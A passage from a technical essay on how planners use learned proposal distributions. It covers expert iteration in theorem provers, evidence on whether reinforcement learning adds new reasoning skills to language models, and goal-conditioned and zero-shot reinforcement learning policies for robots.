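| Problems solved within 32 attempts | 62.3% | 78.3% | 79.9% |
| Average steps in a proof | 21.7 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Average size of the search tree | 2,368 nodes | 162 nodes | 119 nodes |
| Median length of a step | 19 characters | 23 characters | 66 characters |

The last three rows cover the 151 problems that all three versions solved. With only eight attempts per problem, the number solved rose from 134 to 191. On the training problems, the success rate for a single attempt rose from 19.16% to 45.27% over the first four stages.

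After training, the prover needed a search tree about a twentieth of the original size. The final version solved 195 problems, compared with 188 when it was limited to 512 simulations and 193 when its value function was replaced with a constant. Most of its competence on this test therefore seems to come from the proposals, combined with Lean's exact checking. Computation fell by less than tree size did, because the median step took Lean about 3.6 times as long to run.

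Larger language models now do much better than small provers of this kind. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) cites a score of 99.6% on miniF2F for Seed-Prover, which is built on a large language model and also learned by reinforcement learning. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) used general-purpose models as agents, with no additional training, and proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

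Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small search-trained provers could compete with equal computing budgets. Their prover follows AlphaProof's loop and solved 50.8% of miniF2F with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute.

### How the objective gets into the proposals

Reaper-1's training gave each tactic a penalty of one point, however much work it did. In the fifth stage, the share of problems solved rose by less than two percentage points, but the number of steps per proof halved and the steps became nearly three times as long. During part of this stage, Wang and colleagues kept at most two proofs per theorem, choosing those with the lowest total penalty. They report that the model increasingly used Lean constructs that pack several operations into one tactic.

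The policy had learned the objective as written, including its flaw. If someone now gave the search the objective of finding proofs that run quickly, Reaper-1 would still mostly propose long compound tactics, which suit the old way of counting.

Distillation fixes only some parts of the goal in this way. The theorem to be proved is part of the network's input, so the same prover can work on any theorem. AlphaProof's matchmaker assigned proving or disproving at random, and one network learned to do both. But the preference for few steps was the same throughout training and is not an input that a user can change.

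The same loop can train a planner for any objective, provided that something can score the results. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, with almost identical settings, for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game. To build a chess program that plays to lose, an engineer could reverse the sign of z and train a new network. In Millidge's terms, expert iteration provides orthogonality in design, but the resulting planner may not have orthogonality at runtime.

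A designer who wants a different goal should therefore plan to repeat the training, not just replace the objective in a finished planner. Retraining requires a score that a computer can calculate for a very large number of candidates, and some early successes or at least partial credit. The compute needed varies enormously, from 60 chip-days for Reaper-1's main loop to about 80,000 for AlphaProof's.

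The choice of starting policy matters as well. Suppose the delivery company has trained its robot for speed with one perfectly distilled round of best-of-64. A route of median speed is now

64 × 0.5⁶³ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁸

times as likely as before, so the robot will practically never propose it. If that route is the quietest one, a new loop for avoiding pedestrians would do better to start from the policy the robot had before its speed training. Real networks don't forget this thoroughly, and developers can slow the loss by mixing in other data. A tenth of AlphaProof's training examples in the loop came from human-written proofs.

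Expert iteration also answers part of the earlier objection to Armstrong's oracle, that choosing the best of an average novelist's fifty manuscripts still produces an average novelist's book. If the novelist can learn from the manuscripts the oracle picks before writing the next fifty, the proposals gradually improve. Sales are a graded score, so the loop could start without a bestseller among the first fifty. If a goal gives no partial credit, someone would first have to find easier versions of it that the novelist can sometimes achieve.

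## What reinforcement learning adds to a language model's reasoning

Expert iteration trains a policy to imitate its own successes. Developers of reasoning models often use a close relative, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a group of solutions to a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a competition question or a programming task with tests. A solution earns 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. The standard algorithm, GRPO, then gives solution i the weight

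Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and makes solutions with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

Researchers agree that reinforcement learning raises a language model's reasoning scores, but they disagree about why. Some think it only raises the probability of solutions that the base model (the model before this training) could already produce. Others think it creates abilities that the base model lacked. For a planner that uses the model as its proposal distribution, the question is whether training adds new plans to the distribution or only shifts probability among the existing ones.

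### Counting attempts

Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. This is the success rate of best-of-k sampling with a perfect scorer, so it measures coverage. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers don't know p, so they draw n solutions, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as

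1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k solutions from n. The fraction is the chance that k solutions picked from the n are all wrong. With 3 correct solutions out of 256, for example, the estimate for pass@64 is 58%.

A high pass@k means that the model is likely to produce at least one correct solution in k samples, but, as *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) points out, it doesn't show how the model distributes probability across different answers. That distribution matters if the planner has no reliable checker and must vote among its samples.

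### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

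| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt but slightly reduced the share of problems it could solve at all. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a hard American high-school math competition, another trained version of the same model solved 19, while the base model solved those 19 and four more.

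Coverage can fall because training optimises the average success rate of individual attempts. Suppose the base model uses method A in 95% of attempts and method B in 5%, and can't tell which one will solve a given problem. If A works more often, training favours A on every problem. Once B's share drops to 0.01%, the chance that 256 attempts will solve a problem only B can solve falls from almost 100% to 2.5%.

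Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score at large k, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard questions. On a set of school math problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest questions it answered. The pattern was the same in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and kept improving. Yue and colleagues suggest that language models differ because the space of possible texts is so large that a model must rely on its pretraining to get any reward. In their account, this also keeps its attempts close to what it could already produce, and attempts that stray further are mostly nonsense, which training discourages. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, does not have this limit, and in their tests it raised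 success at every number of attempts k.

A language model "could already produce" almost any solution in the sense that it gives nearly every text some probability, and even random typing would solve any problem given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and answer that their base models succeed within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. The dispute is therefore about how unlikely a solution can be before training and still become common afterwards. Their results come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and they leave open whether much more training would change the outcome.

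### Sharpening without training

If training only strengthens what the base model already favours, one should be able to get the same effect by changing how one samples. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with power sampling. They replace the model's probability p(x) for each complete solution x with one proportional to

p(x)^α

where α is greater than 1. With α = 4, a solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

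Power sampling differs from lowering the model's temperature because it sharpens the probabilities of whole solutions, while a lower temperature sharpens each choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word) separately. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and another leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, power sampling squares the probability of each solution. This gives the first opening a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the second 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so power sampling picks the first 57% of the time. A low temperature with the same exponent squares the total probability of each opening, 0.4 and 0.6, so it picks the first only 31% of the time.

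Nobody can compute these probabilities over all possible texts, so the sampler approximates them. It picks a random point in a draft, rewrites everything after that point, and keeps either the new version or the old one according to their relative probabilities. It repeats this many times as the text grows. Karan and Du report that the method, which uses no training or answer checker, nearly matched GRPO on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and beat it on a programming test.

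Later work is less favourable to power sampling. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that accurate sharpening helps only when the base model already suits the task reasonably well, and that ordinary best-of-N often does as well or better. With a Qwen base model, one version of best-of-N scored 32.2% on the science test GPQA, while a fast form of power sampling scored 28.0%.

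### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

The most detailed test of these explanations is *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts per problem. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then changed how the base model generates text and measured how much of that gain each change recovered.

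On AIME, power sampling recovered none of the gain from reinforcement learning. With α = 4 and the same length limit as the trained model, it did no better overall than always taking the base model's most likely next token. It also failed to reach a final answer in 22.4% of attempts, compared with 12.2% for ordinary sampling. On MATH-500, which is easier, it recovered 17.7% of the gain.

This result counts against the narrow sceptical view that training only shifts probability towards the solutions the base model already finds most probable. Power sampling weights solutions by the base model's probabilities, whereas GRPO uses the answer checker. If the right solution is the base model's tenth most probable, sharpening makes it rarer, while training makes it more common. Training could therefore still be shifting probability among existing solutions.

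Zhang and colleagues next built a hybrid of the two models. At each step, it compares the next token that each model ranks most likely given the text so far. If the two tokens match, the hybrid samples from the base model as usual. If they differ, which happens at about 4% of positions, it uses the trained model's choice.

| Method | pass@1 | Share of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
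| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own favourite token at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% |
| Hybrid, with the trained model's token at disagreements | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The trained model usually opens with "Alright, I have this problem", and forcing the base model to start with "Alright" recovers about a third of the gain. The base model otherwise opens in many different ways, often by computing straight away, so the word probably moves it into a more deliberate style. Forcing "Alright, I" worked less well, at 11.6%. The exact share of the gain recovered is uncertain because the base model's score varied by about two points between runs.

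The later replacements add another 5.2 points. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but pausing to check itself evidently helps the model only in the right places. When the researchers forced "Wait" after formulas that led into a new section, pass@1 fell to 4.5%, and a variant that also began with "Alright" scored 0.3%. In a sample of successful hybrid solutions, opening and pause words made up under 3% of the replacements, and about three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording.

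### Why so few tokens matter

A language model writes each token after reading all the previous ones, so replacing one token affects everything that follows. In one solution, just after the text reached a total of 809, the trained model supplied the token "Wait", and the base model went on to check for double counting. The hybrid's solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248 and close to the trained model's 6,504.

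Small improvements also compound, as in the payroll example. If a solution depends on getting five decisions right, raising the chance of each from 63% to 72% increases the success rate from 10% to 19%, about the size of the real gain.

The trained model contributes more than the figure of 4% suggests. In a solution of 6,217 tokens, 4% is about 250 replacements. The base model gives each replacement token a probability of at most one half, because it ranks another token higher, so each replacement moves the hybrid at least one bit away from the base model. The replacements add up to at least 250 bits per solution on average, while choosing the best of a million complete answers gives at most 20.

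Most of those bits probably go into wording that doesn't affect the answer, since the base model solves over 60% of the problems within 256 attempts, which takes only about 8 bits of selection. (They are also easy to miss. Yue and colleagues found that base models consider the trained models' solutions quite likely, but their measure averages over all tokens. If 4% of tokens have a probability of 0.3, they raise it by only about 5%.)

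So the experiment doesn't settle the dispute. The base model writes 96% of the text and carries out the steps competently, which suggests that it already had most of the skills. But the few interventions could still determine the overall approach, and the hybrid uses the trained model at every token to decide when to intervene.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with many more attempts per problem:

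| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% | 29.7% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The base model catches up with the trained model at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the hybrid solves 6.1 points more than the trained model (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). Choosing one of the two models for each whole solution, in proportions that matched the hybrid's pass@1, gave only 61.5%. The trained model's choices are therefore more useful than its own coverage suggests, and one can use them without losing as much variety. The hybrid's lead over the base model is less certain, because its interval just includes zero. Zhang and colleagues say that these results do not show that training created solutions the base model could not reach.

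Evidence from inside the networks also points to small changes. Park, Jeong and Kang (*Thinking Sparks!*, 2025) traced which attention heads become active after training. These heads are the components that move information between positions in a text. Distillation and other training on written solutions activated many new heads. GRPO activated relatively few and dropped those that didn't help, which the researchers describe as optimising existing pathways. But a small change to a network can still greatly change what it writes, as the hybrid shows.

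### Evidence for new skills

The best evidence that reinforcement learning adds skills comes from artificial tasks, where researchers control what the model knows beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model to predict the output of made-up functions that transform strings of letters. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply one function to the result of another, in combinations it had never seen, and the skill extended to longer chains of functions. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data didn't have this effect.

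Reinforcement learning on single functions alone didn't teach the model to combine them; the training problems had to include some combinations. A blog post about the work, also called *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), reports that at large k the base model caught up to the trained model on single functions and nearly did on pairs, but stayed well behind on chains of three or more. Yuan and colleagues therefore argue that the base model catches up only on tasks where it was already fairly good.

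In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned a puzzle game about sorting robots into a new programming language, so that no model could have seen solutions. Qwen3-4B failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems. Ordinary pass-or-fail training failed too, because GRPO learns from differences in score within a group of solutions, and these all scored zero. The researchers instead began by giving partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to pass or fail. The model solved under 1% of the problems for about 450 steps, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

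This result is hard to describe as making familiar solutions more frequent, but it doesn't show that the solutions had zero probability before training. With the study's usual settings, 450 steps involve about 345,000 attempts, so a solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts would turn up around 35 times. On a harder family of puzzles, the model never solved anything, even with partial credit. In a separate task, simulating bouncing balls, a trained model succeeded 60–70% of the time on some problems that combined skills it had learned separately, but it stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

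In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small network from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, one rule at a time, so they could check every step. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to a given letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more tokens than the limit allowed. The base model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each, but after reinforcement learning the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several rules into one valid step, although its earlier training included no examples of this.

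Imitating successful attempts, as in expert iteration, worked less well. GRPO compares successful attempts with failed ones, so it neither encourages nor discourages a useless habit that appears in all of them. Imitation copies the habit along with the useful steps, and in this experiment the model trained by imitation learned many invalid shortcuts.

The network reliably discovered merged steps during reinforcement learning only if its earlier training data included runs of consecutive simplifications. The same number of simplifications scattered among other steps didn't help. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning builds procedures from components the base model has already learned.

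Training Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits gave a similar result. Within 16 attempts, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty. The base model solved almost none of these in 1,024 attempts. In 7 of 9 cases, the trained model also applied a kind of shortcut that training had never required, but it failed in all 11 tries at a shortcut with a different structure. In both experiments, the problems were difficult because of a limit on length. With a higher limit, the base model might have solved some of them step by step, so training may have taught the model to shorten its solutions more than to solve new problems.

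*How does RL induce skill composition?*, by Park, Kaur and Arora, raises a similar doubt about other studies of combined skills, warning that researchers often confuse learning to combine skills with learning to handle longer problems. Other results are less encouraging than those of Yuan and colleagues. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to longer ones if the model had already studied two-part examples, and otherwise produced no improvement. Its reinforcement learning used problems with three to five parts, which may have been too hard for the model to earn any reward, whereas Yuan and colleagues included two-part problems.

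A teacher's solutions can supply the missing first successes. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) identify problems that a model can barely solve or just fails to solve within 256 attempts. They train the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, apply GRPO, and repeat this twice. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. The new ideas may have come from the teacher, so the result supports Yue and colleagues' view of distillation as much as it challenges their view of reinforcement learning.

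### Where the competence lies

Both sides can be right about different tasks. Where the base model sometimes succeeds, reinforcement learning mostly reduces the number of attempts needed. In the AIME results, one attempt by the trained model does about as well as nearly four by the base model, and 64 attempts do about as well as a little under 128. At 256 attempts, the trained model no longer has an advantage. A planner with a perfect answer checker and a large budget would therefore do about as well with the base model, while one that can make only a few attempts, or can't check them, needs the training.

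When a base model almost never succeeds at a task, reinforcement learning can build procedures that no practical amount of sampling would find, if the model has the component skills and something rewards its early progress. Whether the base model succeeds sometimes or almost never, the competence ends up in the proposal distribution, and much of it was there before reinforcement learning began.

All of these experiments train and test for the same objective, a correct answer, so they can't show how well the improved proposals would serve a different one. Suppose a teacher wants plausible wrong answers for a multiple-choice test. A model that has learned to notice double counting might be good at this, because it has learned where people make mistakes, or it might keep steering towards the right answer. It would also offer fewer answers to choose from. In 16 attempts at an AIME problem, Zhang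 and colleagues' trained model gave 8.0 different final answers on average, compared with 9.4 for the base model.

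## Goal-conditioned policies: reusing proposals for a new objective

A developer who expects the objective to change can give the policy the goal as an input from the start. A goal-conditioned policy has the form

π(a | s, g)

which is the probability of action a in situation s when the goal is g. At the depot gate, the delivery robot's policy might turn left with probability 0.9 if the parcel is for the station and 0.1 if it is for the hospital. The goal can be an address, a photo or a written instruction. It can also be a learned numerical code for the goal, as in *Dual Goal Representations* (2025).

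### Learning from trips that missed their goal

Training a goal-conditioned policy requires examples of reaching many goals, but most early attempts fail. Hindsight relabelling turns these failures into examples by treating the state the agent reached as its goal. If a robot sets out for the hospital but ends up at the library, the trip becomes an example of how to reach the library. Parts of a trip can also be used, so a trip past 20 places provides 190 pairs of start and goal, because any earlier place can be the start and any later place the goal.

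In the simplest training method, the policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, given the situation and the relabelled goal. *DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) trained a robot policy this way, using the last image of each recording as the goal. Another option is reinforcement learning with a reward for reaching the relabelled goal. This can find a shorter route by joining pieces of different recordings, whereas imitation copies the detours.

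Relabelling can make a lucky success look like a reliable one. If a drawbridge is raised for boats half the time, a robot that tries to cross it ends up either on the far bank or at the barrier. The engineer labels the failed trips "barrier", so every drawbridge trip labelled "far bank" is a success. A policy that imitates these records will overrate the drawbridge compared with a slower, reliable bridge.

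### What a goal input is worth

Many proposal networks have no goal input. If such a network perfectly imitates records of people pursuing different goals, its plans come from a mixture:

q(plan) = Σ_g p(g) q_g(plan)

Here p(g) is the share of the records with goal g, and q_g is the distribution of plans in those records. Let A be the set of plans that achieve g. No term in the sum is negative, so

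q(A) ≥ p(g) q_g(A)

A planner needs 1/q(A) samples on average to find a plan in A, at most 1/p(g) times as many as it would need with a policy for g alone.

Suppose a robot works in a building where a hall leads to four rooms. In its training records, 60% of trips go to the kitchen, 30% to the study, 10% to the bedroom and none to the storeroom. Half the plans for each of the first three rooms work, and no plan for one of these rooms ends in another of the three. One bedroom plan in 1,000 goes through the wrong door and ends in the storeroom.

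| Goal | Chance that a sampled plan works | Expected samples | With a policy for that goal alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kitchen | 0.30 | 3.3 | 2 |
| Study | 0.15 | 6.7 | 2 |
| Bedroom | 0.05 | 20 | 2 |
| Storeroom | 0.0001 | 10,000 | No such policy |

The storeroom figure depends entirely on accidental wrong turns. Without them, the planner would never find a plan for the storeroom, however many samples it drew. Drawing a tenth of its plans uniformly at random would make finding one possible, but it would take about 10 million samples on average if only one sequence of ten moves in four directions reaches the storeroom.

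For a goal in the mixture, leaving out the goal input adds at most log₂(1/p(g)) bits of search, which is 3.3 bits for the bedroom. With a thousand equally common goals it would add about 10 bits, compared with 66 for the 20-digit lock. A proposal distribution that isn't conditioned on the goal can therefore serve a wide range of objectives, as long as people pursued them in the training data and the planner can score a thousand times as many candidates.

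This guarantee assumes that the network takes its earlier moves into account. Suppose each job consists of three trips from the hall to the same room. After one trip to the bedroom, a network with memory will return there, because only bedroom jobs include that trip. If the network's only input is its current position, it samples a new room each time it is in the hall, so it produces three bedroom trips in a row with probability 0.1³. If half of the plans from bedroom jobs work, the planner then needs 2,000 samples instead of 20.

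When the network takes the goal as an input, the planner again needs two samples for the bedroom. There is no guarantee of how many it will need for the storeroom, because the network has to generalize from the other rooms it was trained on.

### Policies for weighted sums of features

Some objectives are trade-offs rather than places to reach. The delivery robot may have to balance speed against the number of pedestrians it passes, and the right balance may change every week. Successor features provide a policy for any such balance without retraining.

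The method describes each state by a list of features φ(s), such as the minutes, battery and pedestrians that a stretch of street adds. It then assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features:

r(s) = φ(s)ᵀw

The successor features ψ are the discounted totals of the features that the robot will collect if it takes action a and then follows policy π:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …]

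Because the reward is linear in the features, the action's value is ψ^π(s, a)ᵀw. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) contrasts this with an ordinary action-value function, which mixes the environment's dynamics with one task's rewards and is hard to reuse.

Ignoring the discount, the robot's totals for High Street are 11 minutes, 9% of the battery and 80 pedestrians. If the robot loses one point per minute and 0.1 per pedestrian, High Street is worth −19, the canal path −16 and the ring road −16.5, so the robot takes the canal path. A new set of weights requires only three more sums, one for each route.

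However, the totals are for trips in which the robot keeps following π after its first turn. If π always hurries, the robot picks the first turn that would make the trip quietest if it hurried the rest of the way. Self-AIXI had the same weakness when it predicted its own future behavior.

Developers therefore train a whole family of policies π_z, one for each list of weights z, in a single network. In the notation of *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy for weights z is

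π_z(s) = argmax_a ψ(s, a, z)ᵀz

To use the policy for a new reward, someone scores a sample of states and fits a linear regression of the scores on the features, which gives z, the vector that conditions the policy. Researchers call these networks behaviour foundation models and the procedure zero-shot reinforcement learning, because the agent neither plans nor trains after it receives the reward.

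### Forward-backward representations

Successor features require somebody to choose or learn φ separately. Forward-backward representations instead start from the successor measure M, the expected discounted number of future visits to each state s⁺. They approximate it by a product of two learned functions:

M^(π_z)(s, a, s⁺) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s⁺)

F summarises where the agent will go from here, and B summarises each state as a possible destination. The value of an action is the sum of the visits times the rewards, so

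Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s⁺) r(s⁺) = F(s, a, z)ᵀz, where z = Σ B(s⁺) r(s⁺)

and the policy again picks the action with the highest value. If only one state g carries a reward of 1, then z = B(g), and the method reduces to a goal-conditioned policy.

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why z must label both the reward and the policy. In a simpler design where the policy's label is unrelated to the reward, finding the best policy for a new reward can require a compute-intensive search at test time. Training each π_z for the reward that z labels moves that search into training.

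### Where "any reward" stops

*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the regression reconstructs a reward exactly if the reward is a weighted sum of the learned features, and that the resulting policy is then optimal, assuming that training worked perfectly. This guarantee is narrower than the one papers on these methods often promise, which is a near-optimal policy for any reward function. Suppose the city asks the robot to keep away from the hospital at night, and none of the learned features measures that. The regression still returns some weights, perhaps a penalty on pedestrians because the streets round the hospital are busy, and the robot follows a good policy for that reward instead of the one the city intended.

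The size of z also limits which differences between objectives it can represent. If a city has 10,000 positions, a reward function is a list of 10,000 numbers, and at least 9,900 independent changes to that list leave a z with 100 numbers unchanged. Most of those changes may be irrelevant, since realistic objectives have structure, but the designer has to decide before training which differences will matter.

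Some objectives, such as spending equal time in every room, are not sums of rewards and may require random choices. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) shows that the standard method can miss an optimal policy that makes random choices.

The training data can cause problems even when the reward fits the features. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) warns that policies trained on a fixed set of recordings may choose actions outside those recordings, where the learned values generalise badly, as MuZero's did. According to *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), biased value estimates can also reduce a policy to simple imitation, so the new reward hardly affects its actions.

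ψ and F also become less accurate when the environment's dynamics change, because they encode the old dynamics. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) tested a model trained without any variation in dynamics. The model predicted values well only when the parameter governing the environment's transitions was between 0.78 and 0.82.

### Unseen goals on offline benchmarks

OGBench is a widely used set of simulated tasks for goal-conditioned policies. The agent learns only from fixed recordings. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) describes these recordings as task-agnostic, unlike human demonstrations of the task the robot will face. According to *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026), the benchmark tests whether a policy can reach unseen goals and join pieces of different recordings, among other abilities.

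Each environment has five test goals, and researchers usually report the average, but the individual results can be very different. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports the result for each goal in a large maze where the agent moves a point. The table shows four of the thirteen methods.

| Goal | Plain imitation | Flow-based imitation | Implicit value learning | Contrastive learning |
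| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 53% | 98% | 94% | 23% |
| 2 | 3% | 17% | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 17% | 76% | 100% | 67% |
| 4 | 23% | 79% | 3% | 13% |
| 5 | 30% | 87% | 44% | 21% |
| Average | 25% | 71% | 48% | 33% |

Only the destination differs between rows; the maze, physics and recordings are the same. Yet the success rate of implicit value learning goes from 100% to 0%. Seven of the thirteen methods never reached goal 2. Contrastive learning did best there, but its results had a standard deviation of 28 points across training runs. A policy that accepts any goal may therefore be competent for some goals and useless for others nearby, and the average does not show which.

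An alternative is to train a new policy for each goal. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses versions of the same tasks in which researchers fix one goal, add a reward for that goal to the recordings, and train a policy for it alone. The same recordings can be used to train policies for all five goals, even when no single policy can handle all of them.

Robots that take written instructions have similar trouble. *VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that changes familiar tabletop tasks. In one kind of test, the scene stays familiar but the instruction asks for something different. Two well-known policies, OpenVLA and π₀, succeeded in none of these tests. The best policy, a fine-tuned version of π₀'s successor π₀.₅, succeeded 23% of the time.

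### Steering a frozen policy

The planner can also leave the policy unchanged and push its proposals towards the new objective as it generates them. Many robot policies are diffusion models, which start from random numbers and turn them into a movement by removing noise in small steps. At each step the policy estimates the noise ε in the current draft a. Du and Song's DynaGuide replaces this estimate with

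ε(a) − s√(1 − ᾱ) ∇ₐd(a)

A separate world model predicts the outcome of the draft movement, and d is higher when that outcome looks more like pictures of what the user wants and less like pictures of what the user wants to avoid. The gradient ∇ₐd gives the direction in which to change the movement to raise d. The number s sets the strength of this change, and ᾱ depends on the denoising step. The policy supplies the proposals, and the pictures define an objective that the policy never trained on.

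Du and Song tested this in a simulated room with a drawer, a switch, a button, a cabinet door and some loose cubes. The frozen policy produced many different behaviors, with no bias towards any of them. When it was steered towards one fixed object, the robot carried out the intended behavior 70% of the time on average, almost nine times as often as without steering.

A goal-conditioned policy did even better on these tasks, with near-perfect results, because the pictures closely matched its training goals. Du and Song then used pictures in which only the target object was in the right state and everything else, including the robot, was in a random position. The goal-conditioned policy's average success rate fell below 10%, while the steered policy did 5.4 times as well. A separate objective therefore works better than a goal input when the goals don't look like the training goals.

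Steering also worked better than selection. When Du and Song sampled several movements from the frozen policy and chose the best by the same score, the robot handled the loose cubes no better than without steering. Selection is subject to the N-fold limit, but a gradient can change the movement itself, as PILOT's search did. The difference was clearest for rare behaviour. After the researchers removed 99% of the switch-on examples from the policy's training data, the steered policy still turned the switch on 40% of the time.

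The gain was much smaller when the goal was entirely outside the policy's training. Du and Song took a policy that had only ever placed cups on saucers and steered it towards touching a computer mouse. The world model had been trained on recordings of people handling computer mice. Steering doubled the number of times the robot touched the mouse, but it still went for the cup more often.

VLS uses the same idea but gets its objective from a vision-language model, which reads the instruction and writes a scoring program for each stage of the task. This raised the fine-tuned policy's success rate from 23% to 39% when the instruction changed, and from 24% to 35% when objects had moved but the instruction stayed the same. In a test on a real robot arm, a mug that the policy had never seen replaced a banana. The score rose from 0% to 40% over 20 trials, with half credit for only grasping the mug.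 Without the gradient, success in simulation dropped to almost zero.

VLS argues that frozen policies already have the necessary motor skills and fail only because they can't apply them to a new task. The improvement supports this for some tasks. But the robot still failed over 60% of the time on the changed simulated tasks, so either the scoring programs were often poor or some of the skills were missing.

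*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the original policy frozen and uses the new reward to train a second network, which chooses the random noise the policy starts from. The policy then turns that noise into a movement as usual. The method can reach exactly those movements that the policy can produce from some starting noise, so it works only if the policy is "steerable" enough.

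### Reading a world model out of a policy

Steering keeps the predictor and the policy in separate networks. A policy that was good enough at enough goals would not need a separate predictor, because one could reconstruct the environment's dynamics from its choices. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved this under the following assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its rules don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
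- The agent sees the full state, and its policy is deterministic.
- The goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as "reach the gate, then press the buzzer", or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Let p be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. From the policy alone, one can compute an estimate p̂ that satisfies

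|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose the delivery robot faces a gate that opens on 30% of presses of the buzzer, and it has to press the buzzer 100 times. If it first turns left, the gate has to open at most k times, and if it first turns right, the gate has to open more than k times. An ideal robot turns right for every k up to 29 and left from 30 onwards, because 30 is the median number of openings. We can therefore estimate the probability from the value of k at which its first move changes, without watching it press the buzzer. This task is a sequence of 201 steps, and if δ is 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.05.

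Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal for every goal about the next state even if none of the transition probabilities can be recovered from it, since the policy only has to select the best action.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals with a depth setting of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The error fell even though these agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, so the procedure seems fairly robust. But each agent learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the test shows that one can recover a model from an agent's choices without showing that agents trained without a model contain one.

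### Randomness, hidden states and uneven agents

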